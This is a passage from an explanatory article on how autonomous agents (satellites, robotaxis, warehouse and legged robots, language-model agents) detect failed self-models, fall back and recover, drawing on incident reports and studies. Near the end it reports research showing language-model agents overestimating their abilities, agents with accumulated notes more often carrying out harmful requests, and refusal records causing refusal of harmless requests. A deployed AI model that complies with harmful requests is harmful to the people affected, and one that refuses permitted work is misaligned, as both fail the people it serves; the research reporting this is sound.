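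There were also 34 crashes, all because the computer didn't run the safe controller soon enough after the decision module had correctly switched to it. If these were in addition to the 109 successful takeovers, about one takeover in four failed. The researchers expect that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent such crashes, but they didn't test one. A fallback can thus depend on the order in which a computer runs its programs.

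### Vehicles that cannot just stop

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so it needs a condition it can reach by itself, which engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name overstates what the term means. It refers to a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash, and that risk need not be the lowest available. SAE J3016, which defines the term, also states that safety is outside its scope. A car stopped on a railway crossing could fit the definition.

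Even on an ordinary road, a car may have to choose between stopping in its lane and pulling over. Stopping at once needs only the brakes, but other cars may hit the stopped car or be unable to pass. Pulling over reduces those risks if the car can still steer, can locate itself and has a clear path to the kerb. It should pull over only when it has good reason to believe all three conditions hold.

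An aircraft in flight has no such choice. An aeroplane has to keep moving through the air to stay up, so slowing down too much is dangerous, and a drone with several rotors falls if it cuts its motors. An aircraft can safely do nothing only on the ground, and getting there takes controlled flight. Its fallback has to use whatever controls still respond and begin while the aircraft has enough energy left to land.

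*SOTER* applies this to a drone's battery, with a safe controller that lands the drone. If $b$ is the remaining charge, the decision module orders a landing when

$$b - c_{\max} < b_{\text{land}}.$$

Here $c_{\max}$ is the most charge that any commands could use in the next two checking intervals, and $b_{\text{land}}$ is the charge needed to land from the greatest height the drone reaches. If those are 2 and 15 per cent of a full battery, the drone starts to land when its charge falls below 17 per cent. Using the greatest height makes the drone land earlier than necessary, but the calculation is simple and designers can do it before the flight. The calculation still relies on the self-model, because if a damaged rotor used more power, both figures would be too low.

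A spacecraft stays in orbit without doing anything, but it can't go without power for long. Its *safe mode* therefore suspends the mission, turns the solar panels towards the sun and waits for commands from the ground. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) describes how an X-ray observatory was supposed to do this. The satellite would first switch to its spare control computer, sensors and thrusters. If its gyroscopes measured a rotation faster than 0.08 degrees a second, it would fire thrusters to slow down. Next it would look for the sun, turning about each of its three axes if necessary. Once its panels faced the sun, it would spin slowly at 0.25 degrees a second to save fuel. If the search began in the Earth's shadow, it would turn even more slowly and wait for daylight.

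Even a satellite safe mode that ends in near inactivity has to begin with actions whose results the satellite can predict, because each step before the final wait needs a working sensor or thruster.

### Hitomi, the satellite that corrected a rotation it didn't have

The Japanese space agency JAXA lost its Hitomi satellite on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. Hitomi measured its rotation with gyroscopes and corrected for their drift with a star tracker, a camera that works out the satellite's orientation from the stars. After every turn towards a new target, the software reset its estimate of the drift and gave new readings a lot of weight, so that astronomers could begin observing sooner. The estimate would jump briefly, and the star tracker would then bring it back to normal.

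According to JAXA's reconstruction, the star tracker lost its stars that day just after the reset, and the drift estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour. The satellite was still, but its software calculated that it was rotating and used its reaction wheels (flywheels that turn a spacecraft one way by spinning the other way) to cancel the rotation. This set Hitomi turning at about one revolution every 17 hours.

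The star tracker recovered about four minutes later, but the software discarded its readings. JAXA's designers had programmed the software to do this whenever a reading differed from its own estimate by more than 1 degree, because the star tracker was sometimes noisy and the gyroscopes were usually accurate. The error in the estimate grew by 21.7 degrees an hour, so it passed 1 degree in less than three minutes. As the error kept growing, the software became less likely to accept a correct reading.

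Hitomi also had a sun sensor, which could have shown that its panels were turning away from the sun. The software checked for a wrong sun angle, but it calculated the angle from the same faulty estimate. The designers left the sun sensor out of this check because its accurate field of view was 20 degrees, while the satellite could point up to 30 degrees off during normal work. Using the sensor could have triggered needless safe modes and interrupted observations. At the last contact, the panels' axis was about 123 degrees away from the sun.

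By then the reaction wheels were close to their limit. Magnetic coils normally took momentum out of them by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, but the coils didn't work properly because the satellite was in the wrong orientation. JAXA estimated that shortly after 10:06 the wheels passed the limit and the software switched to the safe mode that used thrusters.

Switching to thrusters was the right kind of response when Hitomi's wheels could no longer control it, but the thruster settings were wrong. Four weeks earlier, the satellite had extended a boom that changed how its mass was distributed, so a support company had worked out new settings. An operator doing this for the first time didn't know to enter certain negative numbers as positive ones. Nobody tested the resulting settings in the simulator before JAXA sent them to the satellite. In JAXA's simplified example, a request to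 turn one way about an axis fires the thrusters that turn the satellite the other way. A controller firing thrusters to slow the spin would therefore speed it up, then fire them again to correct the faster spin.

The parts that broke off could withstand rotation of 90 to 150 degrees a second, depending on the part and the axis. Even the lower figure is about 15,000 times the satellite's rotation rate when it entered safe mode. The solar panels and the boom came off at about 10:37. The final contact had ended at 10:04, so JAXA had to reconstruct the last half-hour by simulation, but the simulated spin was fast enough to break the panels.

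The two errors were of different kinds. The drift estimate misled the software about what the satellite was doing, while the thruster settings were a faulty part of the software's self-model, the one part that safe mode required. Switching to spare thrusters doesn't help when the instructions for using thrusters are wrong. Fallbacks are particularly exposed to such errors because an agent that seldom uses one has few chances to notice that its predictions are wrong.

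According to JAXA, an independent check by a sun sensor with a wider view could have interrupted the sequence hours earlier. The satellite could have entered a milder safe mode once the sun was more than 30 degrees off. That mode used the wheels, and the switch to the spare computer would have reset the drift estimate, so the satellite would not have needed its thrusters. JAXA now recommends using actual measurements, such as the sun sensor's output or the power from the panels, when star-tracker data are unavailable. Someone also needed to check the thruster settings in the simulator before sending them.

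### The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Their reports did not cover safety engineering, so Koopman combined their timelines to see what engineers could learn.

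The car hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, for which the planned response was to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over. The car began pulling over one-twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

Several errors led to this. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car failed to detect where she was and misjudged both which part of it had hit her and its own position. Koopman adds that the car diagnosed the impact using tracking from just before it, when the car's own body hid much of her from its laser sensors. Exponent found no faulty hardware or software. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the components did what their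 designers had specified, but the specification didn't cover the situation.

The car had evidence that contradicted a side impact. It had tracked a pedestrian until a fraction of a second before it hit something. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't classify or track them. The car lacked a rule requiring it to account for a person who had just disappeared from its tracking before it moved again. Koopman argues that it should at least have needed permission from remote staff to move. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known about an impact and investigated before driving on.

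Two seconds after the pullover began, the left front wheel was spinning at perhaps 32 km/h, far faster than the car was moving, because the pedestrian's body resisted the motion. Two seconds later, the software responded to the wheel slip by entering a degraded mode, and the car rolled to a halt three seconds after that. Without that response, the car might have dragged her up to 30 m. The software detected only that commands to the wheels no longer had their usual effect, which was enough to justify stopping even though it never identified a person under the car.

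The car's brakes, steering and motor all worked, so this didn't begin as a self-model failure. But once a person was under the car, a command that would normally have moved it harmlessly to the kerb had a very different result. The car could have stayed put, which, unlike pulling over, didn't depend on knowing what it had hit. Staying put can still do harm, because a stopped car may be resting on someone or blocking an ambulance. Cruise had already been in conflict with San Francisco over cars that obstructed traffic and emergency crews.

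The recall that followed covered 950 units, according to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA quotes Cruise as saying that the software could make a car pull over "instead of remaining stationary". Cruise changed the subsystem that detects collisions. A better classifier will make this mistake less often, but the car would still choose whether to stay or move based on one judgement about the collision, unless something else has to confirm that judgement.

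### Handing over to a person

An agent that asks a person for help hands over the decision, but the person may have no better means of carrying it out. A remote operator who tells the warehouse robot to brake still relies on the same worn brake. A worker standing nearby can clear the aisle, block the wheels or press a button that cuts the power. Designers therefore have to choose who receives the request based on which faults that person can address.

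They also have to decide when the robot should ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan. In one example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the method adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a confidence level to each.

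KnowNo uses conformal prediction, the method for setting alarm thresholds from recorded errors, to decide which options are still plausible. The researchers collect 400 example situations and record how far the model's confidence in the correct option fell short of 1. If they allow failure in 15 per cent of cases, the limit $\hat q$ is the 341st smallest shortfall. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option $y$ whose confidence $f(y)$ is high enough:

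$$C = \{\, y : f(y) \ge 1 - \hat q \,\}.$$

If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who chooses one or halts the robot. Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.8, so an option needs a confidence of at least 0.2 to remain. If the plastic bowl has a confidence of 0.5 and the metal one 0.3, both remain and the robot asks. If the confidences are 0.7 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl remains, so the robot uses it.

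The set contains the correct option in at least 85 per cent of new situations from the same source as the examples. The robot therefore completes at least 85 per cent of its tasks, as long as the person answers correctly and the robot can do what it plans. Ren and colleagues set the limit a little more strictly, so that the 85 per cent guarantee holds with 99 per cent probability for the one set of examples they collected. For plans of several steps, they use the model's lowest confidence in any correct step.

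The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. GPT-3.5, an older language model, was biased towards certain answer letters, but with KnowNo it still chose correct plans 87 per cent of the time in a kitchen task, against a target of 85 per cent. It needed help in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for a better model.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a real robot arm that sorted toy food over several steps, with a target success rate of 75 per cent. It completed 74 per cent of 50 trials and asked for help at 58 per cent of steps. A simpler method, which kept adding options until their combined confidence was high enough, completed 72 per cent and asked at 72 per cent of steps. A robot that never asked completed 38 per cent. KnowNo still needed a person at some point in 92 per cent of trials.

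In KnowNo's kitchen tests, a mobile robot using the better model chose the correct plan in 87 per cent of cases but completed only 76 per cent of its tasks, so about one correct plan in eight failed during execution. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out a correct plan successfully, which Ren and colleagues name as a main limitation. A warehouse robot that was certain which shelf to visit would set off without asking for help, even if its brake was worn. KnowNo also counts all failures alike, whether the robot puts a block on the wrong side of a bowl or a metal bowl in the microwave. An agent that has to know when it can't trust its own actions also needs to monitor its prediction errors, and it should ask for help after a large error even when only one plan is plausible.

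Help also has to arrive in time. An agent can rely on a person only if

$$t_{\text{safe}} > t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}},$$

where $t_{\text{safe}}$ is how long it can stay safe alone and the other terms are the time the person needs to notice the request, work out what is happening and respond. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, which is quick, but the car had begun to move again after less than two. They saw the pedestrian on its bonnet in a delayed video while it was already pulling over.

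Hitomi's operators had far longer, but most of the delay came from not noticing the problem. At 05:49, almost five hours before the satellite broke up, a ground station in Spain received data showing that it was wrongly oriented and low on power. But JAXA was using its overseas stations that morning only to measure the satellite's distance, and nobody checked its condition. The operators were supposed to watch for the software repeatedly rejecting a star tracker's readings, but the project had not properly communicated this procedure.

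The warehouse robot's designers can work out whether it has time to ask a remote worker. At 1 m/s and 5 m from a crossing, it has five seconds. If the worker usually needs ten to respond, the robot can't use the request as its fallback while it is moving. It has to stop first, without using the suspect brake, and then ask.

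## Rebuilding the self-model and returning to the task

An agent relearns what its actions do by predicting their results, acting, and correcting its predictions. Caution can interrupt this process, because a cautious agent acts less and may stop using its predictions. A parked warehouse robot, for instance, gets no new readings of its brake. To return to its task, the agent needs a way to learn while still being cautious.

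### A cautious rule that slowed learning

Heinrich ran into this conflict when he built a computer model of how people learn his spaceship game, which has drift zones where the controls stop working. He fitted the model to the steering of the same 26 people whose ratings of control he had analysed. The drift always moved the ship 230 pixels in a direction shown by a red bar, so players had to learn this distance to choose where to enter each zone and avoid the obstacles.

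Heinrich used ACT-R, a general framework for simulating human thought that stores facts and past episodes separately from rules for action. The forward model predicts the push as $\hat d = aI + b$, where $I$ encodes the side the bar is on, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers the model has to learn. After each zone, it compares the prediction with the actual push $d$ and makes three updates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
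e &= d - \hat d\\
a &\leftarrow a + \frac{\eta_0}{1+\sigma}\, e\, I, \qquad b \leftarrow b + \frac{\eta_0}{1+\sigma}\, e\\
\sigma &\leftarrow \max(\sigma_{\min},\; 0.9\,\sigma + 0.1\,e^2)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\eta_0$ is a base learning rate and $\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty, which large errors keep high and small errors reduce.

The model normally chooses where to enter a zone by simulating the ship's path from three to ten possible points and taking the one whose path hits the fewest obstacles. In the first version, whenever $\sigma$ was above 0.8, it stopped simulating and entered at a point that offset the predicted push, plus or minus a margin that grew with $\sigma$, regardless of where the obstacles were. Heinrich expected this fallback to resemble the caution of people who are still learning.

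In the best-fitting version, $\sigma$ started at 2.0. It can shrink by at most 10 per cent per zone, so even if every prediction was right, the model had to go through at least nine zones before it could start simulating. The model took about 44 runs to settle on a stable way of entering zones, whereas people took about 9. When Heinrich removed the fallback and refitted the model, it took about 14 runs.

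| | People | Model with fallback | Model without fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs before a stable strategy | 9 | 44 | 14 |
| Runs that passed no zone | 29.3% | 29.6% | 36.6% |
| Runs that passed all four zones | 24.8% | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| Average zones passed per run | 1.77 | 1.65 | 1.53 |

Without the fallback, the model also learned in the same direction as people, from near the centre of the corridor outwards. People had a small head start because they had already practised on at least two drift zones.

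Heinrich concludes that the fallback slowed learning because a model that makes no predictions gets no useful errors to learn from. This doesn't quite fit his equations, in which the fallback still uses the predicted push $\hat d$, so the model could compare that prediction with the actual push. The fallback did skip simulating the ship's path past the obstacles. Heinrich's other suggestion fits the equations better: entry points chosen without regard to obstacles left the model with memories that were little use later. The second fit also changed other settings, including how fast the model reinforced successful rules, so removing the fallback may not account for the whole improvement.

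The model without the fallback learned three times as fast, but it failed in the first zone more often and passed fewer zones on average. A few more crashes may be acceptable in exchange for faster learning in this game, where a crash only ends the run, but they would not be for a robot that loses 10,000 units per collision.

### Predicting without relying on the prediction

These results suggest that an agent should keep predicting when it is uncertain, but it need not act on those predictions. It can record what it expects each action to do, compare that with the result and correct its self-model, while choosing its actions by a more cautious rule. This is an inference from Heinrich's study, which didn't test a model that predicted throughout but chose its entry points by a cautious rule that took account of obstacles. Heinrich does propose a less abrupt fallback, in which a model simulates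 less far ahead when it is more uncertain.

For the warehouse robot, the cautious rule might be to drive at half speed and leave an extra metre of room. The robot would still predict every stopping distance and learn from its errors, but a wrong prediction couldn't shorten that gap. Designers would wait until the predictions had proved accurate before letting them influence its speed again.

Cautious actions help rebuild the self-model only if they use the part in doubt. A parked robot can predict where it would have stopped, but it can't check the prediction. A robot that only makes slow stops won't discover that its brake fails at full speed, so finding some faults requires deliberate tests.

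### Movements that tell self-models apart

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described in 2006 a four-legged robot that chose its own tests. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. After one random movement, it generated 15 candidate self-models that could explain how its body had tilted. It then searched for the movement on which these models disagreed most, carried it out and used the result to improve the models. After 16 movements, it used the best model to work out a way of walking.

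The researchers ran 30 experiments with chosen movements and 30 with each of two methods that used random movements. With chosen movements, the robot worked out the correct layout of its body 13 times, compared with 7 and 8 times for the random methods. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The remaining length was 9.7 cm, and the robot's estimate of it was off by an average of 2.2 cm with chosen movements and by 5.6 and 4.6 cm with random ones. With a revised self-model, the robot found a new gait and moved forward again.

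Even with chosen movements, 17 of the 30 experiments on the intact robot ended with the wrong layout. The experiments after the damage were easier because the robot started from its best earlier model and only had to work out whether any limbs had changed length. Agreement among the candidate models correlated only moderately with their accuracy (0.43), so an agent shouldn't return to its task just because its self-models agree.

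Earlier robots could need hundreds of thousands of movements to recover. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover couldn't risk so many, since it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. Choosing tests well reduces their number, but the most informative movement may also be the most dangerous, and Bongard's robot chose tests only by how much its candidate self-models disagreed about the result. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) avoids random test movements to prevent further damage. Its robot walks with its normal gait while a motion sensor records the result, then compares the recording with simulations of probable damage. The robot must still walk while damaged, using a gait designed for an intact body.

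### Searching a map of gaits

An agent can also recover without working out what is wrong. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot with a map of about 13,000 gaits, computed in simulation before any damage. The map arranges gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, and stores a predicted speed for each. When the robot slows down unexpectedly, it tries a promising gait, measures its speed, and revises its predictions for that gait and similar ones. It stops when a gait it has tried has a measured speed above 90 per cent of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait.

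Cully and colleagues tested a walking robot after shortening one leg, cutting power to it, removing it, or removing two legs. Across these four kinds of damage, the robot took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds to find a new gait. The damage had slowed its standard gait from 0.24 m/s to between 0.03 and 0.05 m/s, and the new gaits reached median speeds between 0.17 and 0.24 m/s. The same method let a robot arm reach its target again in tests of 14 kinds of joint damage, usually in fewer than 10 trials.

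This stopping rule would be a poor test of whether to resume a task. Every trial that is slower than predicted can lower the best prediction, and with it the speed a gait has to reach. If the best prediction has fallen to 0.10 m/s, a gait that reaches 0.091 m/s ends the search, even if the task requires 0.20 m/s. The rule also depends only on speed, so the search could end with a fast gait that sometimes makes the robot fall.

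Searching a map is fast, but it depends on what the map contains. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* notes that methods which adapt behaviour directly often assume that the damaged robot still resembles the simulated one, whereas rebuilding the self-model can cope with very large changes. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) had a four-legged robot learn a repertoire of gaits from five hours of real movement instead of simulation. Training penalised postures outside a safe set the researchers had defined. Their method did better than two comparison methods in 5 of 9 simulated damage scenarios and 3 of 5 real ones. When whole legs were disabled in simulation, a method that kept only eight near-optimal gaits often did better.

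*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes a controller that chooses each movement from recent sensor readings, without a separate search. Researchers trained it on simulated robots with different limbs missing. It kept a real four-legged robot working in three damage scenarios that were not part of its training.

### When a short test misleads

A gait that works for a second may not keep working. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) studies this problem with a simulated six-legged robot. Before any recovery test, Kim ran candidate gaits repeatedly on simulated damaged robots and recorded how each gait's quality changed. A newly damaged robot then uses these records to choose among 24 gaits, tests one for 0.75 seconds, and extends the test if the gait looks promising.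 Between tests it walks with the best gait found so far. No one resets the robot, so each test starts from whatever position it is already in.

To rank an untried gait, the robot subtracts part of its uncertainty from the gait's predicted score. On 27 development tasks, removing this deduction lowered the quality of the final gait by 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 108 new tasks, final quality was 0.106 higher with the full method than with a simplified version of Cully's, and the share of very poor final gaits was 27.8 percentage points lower.

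Testing was not always worthwhile, however. Kim also scored the whole recovery, including the tests. By that measure, the method was only 0.009 better than keeping the original gait, a difference that could be chance. The original gait still worked fairly well when a leg joint had locked. In those cases, the final gait improved by 0.098 but the score for the whole recovery fell by 0.035, though this fall could also be chance. An agent that still works tolerably well may thus lose more by experimenting than it gains, especially if it won't use the new behaviour for long.

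Kim's robot stops testing after poor results, such as two failed tests in a row, and then uses the best gait it has found. That makes sense when the aim is to keep walking, but an agent that puts safety first should stay in its fallback after the same results. The final check also lasted only three seconds, which is short for a robot that may have to walk for hours.

### Choosing safe test actions

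The warehouse robot can combine Bongard's method with the requirement that a test be safe under every self-model it hasn't ruled out. With two candidates, the best test $a$ solves

$$\max_a \frac{|\mu_1(a) - \mu_2(a)|}{s(a)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i R_i(a) \le \delta,$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the results that the two self-models predict, $s$ is the usual spread of the results, $R_i$ is the chance of harm if self-model $i$ is right, and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable chance.

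At full speed, the stopping distances of a sound brake and a worn one differ by two standard deviations. At half speed, the expected distances are 0.125 m for the sound brake and 0.15 m for the worn one. If the distance sensor contributes an error of 0.02 m at either speed, the half-speed distances differ by only about 1.1 standard deviations, and the robot needs between three and four half-speed stops to get as much evidence as one full-speed stop provides. The full-speed test is better if the robot has several metres of empty floor, but neither test is acceptable in a busy aisle.

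A slow stop is still a good first test, because it limits the harm from an unforeseen fault. A program whose file commands may not work as expected can similarly try them on a temporary copy, provided it can confirm that it is working on the copy.

### How much evidence to require

Three stops of 0.60 m raised the robot's estimated probability that its brake was worn to 0.803. Three test stops of 0.50 m would lower it to 0.010, below the 0.022 threshold at which the robot slows down. To make the cautious mode harder to leave than to enter, the designers could require a probability below 0.001, which would take five such test stops.

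If the brake really is worn, the robot has to learn its new stopping distance. Suppose it averages four test stops and brakes accordingly. If the spread is still 0.05 m, about 93 per cent of its deliveries will stop within 0.10 m of the mark, close to the 95 per cent it would achieve if it knew the average exactly. Learning the spread takes more stops. An estimate from four stops is typically off by about 40 per cent, and one from 20 stops by about 16 per cent. A robot that resumes work after four stops may therefore know how weak its brake is but not whether the brake has become erratic.

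The new self-model should also predict stops it hasn't learned from, since almost any model can be adjusted to fit a few past readings. Those stops should involve the same loads and speeds as the work, and a sensor that doesn't rely on the suspect part should measure them. The designers should set the required accuracy beforehand, so that they don't lower it after disappointing tests.

### Restoring one ability at a time

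*Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) splits recovery into stabilising the body and then improving the gait, and tests this on a six-legged robot. The warehouse robot could likewise show that it can stop reliably before working on speed. It might begin with slow, light deliveries in an empty aisle, then try full speed there, then return to aisles with people in them, and carry heavy loads last. None of the studies of damaged robots tested a staged return like this.

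Each stage should change only one thing. If the robot regained its speed, its heavy loads and its access to busy aisles all at once and then overshot, it wouldn't know which change was responsible and would have to give up all three. If it had added only heavy loads, it could return to light ones and keep working.

A relapse should count for more than the original alarm, because it suggests that the fault comes and goes. Suppose an intermittent fault makes the brake behave like a worn one on half its stops. A stop of 0.60 m favours this fault over a sound brake by 4.2 to 1, while a stop of 0.50 m counts against it by only 1.8 to 1. After three stops of each kind, the evidence still favours the fault by about 13.5 to 1. If the robot considered only a permanently worn brake and a sound one, the same six stops would cancel out and leave its estimate unchanged.

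After a relapse, the robot should return to the most restricted stage and need more evidence to leave it. It can also start its cumulative-sum test at half the alarm limit, as engineers do after a doubtful repair.

### When to leave relearning to a workshop

An intermittent fault is one of the best reasons to call a technician. Suppose the brake sometimes fails completely. The robot would need 299 stops in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the brake fails on fewer than 1 in 100 stops, while a technician might find a loose cable in minutes.

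The robot should also leave the job to a person when none of its self-models fits. Heinrich distinguishes an imprecise model from one that leaves out a cause. Practice improves an imprecise model, and Heinrich's own model learned quickly partly because he had given it a formula of the right form. But suppose the warehouse robot takes 1.20 m to stop, which neither a sound brake nor a worn one explains. It might learn to predict that distance without knowing that a leak will make the next stop even longer.

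Relearning is also the wrong choice if every informative test is dangerous, if testing makes the damage worse, or if the part in doubt keeps the robot safe during the test. Even when the robot could relearn safely, repairing it may be better, because relearning doesn't restore the shorter stopping distance.

A rover on another planet can't be taken to a workshop, so its operators may have to accept a test that a warehouse manager would forbid, or give the rover a smaller job that doesn't need the damaged part.

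## Testing an agent, and what tests of language-model agents have found

To find out whether an agent puts safety first when its self-model fails, testers can make the self-model fail on purpose. If they waited for the warehouse robot's brake to wear out, they wouldn't know when the wear began, so they couldn't measure how long the robot took to detect it.

### Changing what commands do

The testers put a layer of software between the agent and its motors or tools, and use it to change the effects of commands without telling the agent. The table gives examples for the robot and for a program that manages files.

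| Change | Warehouse robot | File-managing program |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The brake weakens by 1 per cent at every stop | Each save takes longer than the last |
| Delay | The brake responds 0.1 seconds late | A file changes a minute after the success message |
| Reversal | A command to turn left turns the robot right | "Archive" restores a file and "restore" archives it |
| Missing effect | Some braking commands do nothing | Some saves report success but write nothing |

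Different faults can look the same at first. When the robot brakes from 1 m/s, a delay of 0.1 seconds adds 0.10 m to its stopping distance, and a worn brake can add the same distance. At half speed, the delay adds 0.05 m and the wear adds only 0.025 m. A robot that attributes every long stop to wear would therefore overshoot at half speed if the cause was a delay. A test with only worn brakes wouldn't reveal this.

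The fault should begin at a random moment, and many runs should have no fault, so that the robot can't learn to expect one. The testers also have to give the robot a safe option that works despite the fault, such as staying parked or calling a worker. If the robot has no way to avoid a collision, the testers can't learn from the collision how it ranks its goals. Taking the safe option should mean losing the delivery, because otherwise the robot could choose it even if it ranked the delivery above safety.

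A robot that drives at full speed with a worn brake may have missed the wear, or it may have noticed and put the delivery first. Testers can find out which by repeating some runs after telling the robot about the fault. If it then slows down, its ranking was sound and its self-model was wrong. If it still drives at full speed, it either ranks the delivery too high or underestimates the danger. Asking it to record its estimate of the chance of a collision before it sets off can help testers tell which.

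The testers need several measures, because an agent can do well on any one of them for the wrong reason.

| Measure | What the testers record | How an agent can do well for the wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Actions between the start of the fault and the agent's response | It is always cautious |
| Harm | Collisions, lost files or other damage | It is too incapable to do any |
| Task loss | Work lost compared with fault-free runs | It ignores the fault |
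| Needless fallbacks | Share of fault-free runs in which it slows or stops | It never falls back |
| Recovery | Actions between the repair and normal work, and any relapse | It never stopped working |

To see whether an agent gains anything by adapting, testers can compare it with one that is always cautious and one that never is. A test with many faults makes constant caution look better than it is in normal work. If half the brakes in a test of 1,000 deliveries are worn, always slowing has an expected loss of 7,000 units, while slowing only after a stop longer than 0.570 m has an expected loss of about 18,200. Yet the second policy is better when only 1 per cent of brakes are worn. Testers should report faulty and fault-free runs separately, then weight them by how often each occurs in normal work.

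### How many trials without a collision are enough

A short test without a collision is weak evidence of safety. If each trial has a chance $p$ of a collision and the trials are independent, the chance of no collision in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

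After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is about 0.003, six times the robot's cap of 0.0005 collisions per delivery. The bound falls to the cap after about 6,000 clean trials, or about 9,500 trials if there is one collision. Even a robot whose true risk is a tenth of the cap would have about a 26 per cent chance of at least one collision in 6,000 trials.

The testers should also apply the cap to the runs with a fault, rather than to the average over all deliveries. Few brakes are worn, so a robot that never slows has an average collision chance of only 0.0001 and would meet the cap without ever responding to a fault. With a worn brake its chance is 0.01, so it would average 60 collisions in 6,000 trials. Driving slowly would still lead to about six, so in these runs the robot can meet the cap only by parking most of the time.

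The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real work. Repeating one fault in one aisle 6,000 times shows little about how the robot handles other faults or other aisles. Simulated trials are much cheaper, but their bound applies to the real robot only as far as the simulator is accurate.

### Language models that overestimate their own ability

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses each action, such as running a command or sending an email. If the model could predict which tasks it would fail, it could decline them or ask for help. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short programming tasks. Each model estimated its chance of success before each task, and separately attempted the task.

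Every model overestimated how often it would succeed, but most were better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they could do. These are separate skills. A model that gives 0.9 to every task it will solve and 0.8 to every task it will fail is overconfident, but its designers can correct for that by having it decline any task it rates below 0.85. If it gives 0.9 to every task, no threshold will help. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, although the more capable Claude models appeared to be better at this and were also less overconfident.

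To test whether models become more cautious after failing, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine paid programming contracts in a row. The model could accept or decline each contract, gaining a dollar if it accepted and succeeded and losing a dollar if it accepted and failed. It could see its earlier decisions and their results. Each contract had a 50 per cent chance of being within the model's ability, so a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that could perfectly predict its own success would average 50 cents per contract offered. The researchers ran 512 sequences.

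Every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50 per cent, even though it had failed about half the contracts it accepted. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its earnings rose. It had lowered its estimates slightly and declined many more contracts, which helped because those it still accepted were somewhat more likely to succeed. It had not become any better at recognising which tasks it could do. An agent can thus make better decisions by becoming more cautious, even if its self-model remains poor.

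The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates. A model that puts its chance of success at 80 per cent expects to gain 60 cents from a contract and should accept it, but if its real chance is 50 per cent, it gains nothing on average. This is good evidence that the models had a wrong self-model, but not that they ranked their goals wrongly. The experiment couldn't reveal much about ranking because it measured both success and failure in dollars and nobody could get hurt.

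Longer tasks gave the models more information about how they were doing, but this often didn't improve their predictions. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software problems and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every step. All ten were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so their estimates separated the two groups better early on than near the end. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

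The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded. The researchers measured how well models estimate their success on a whole task, which is coarser than predicting what one command will do. They also left the tools working normally, so they tested whether models overestimate their abilities, not whether models notice when an ability changes.

Language models may judge how much they know more accurately than what they can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to list everything they knew about a topic and checked whether they recalled too much, too little or the right amount. Sufficiently large models could gauge how much they knew. But the task didn't require them to predict the effects of an action, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on overconfidence.

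### When past success makes an agent readier to act

Some agents keep notes on past tasks and consult them before new ones. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models collect notes from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. All seven became more likely to carry these out. In web-browsing tests, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37 to 51 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17 to 22 per cent. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38 and 17 per cent, so the content of the notes caused the increase.

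Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to the notes describing how to complete tasks but not when to refrain. The agents also did worse when they consulted more notes at once. Records of past refusals reduced unsafe behaviour but led agents to refuse harmless requests too.

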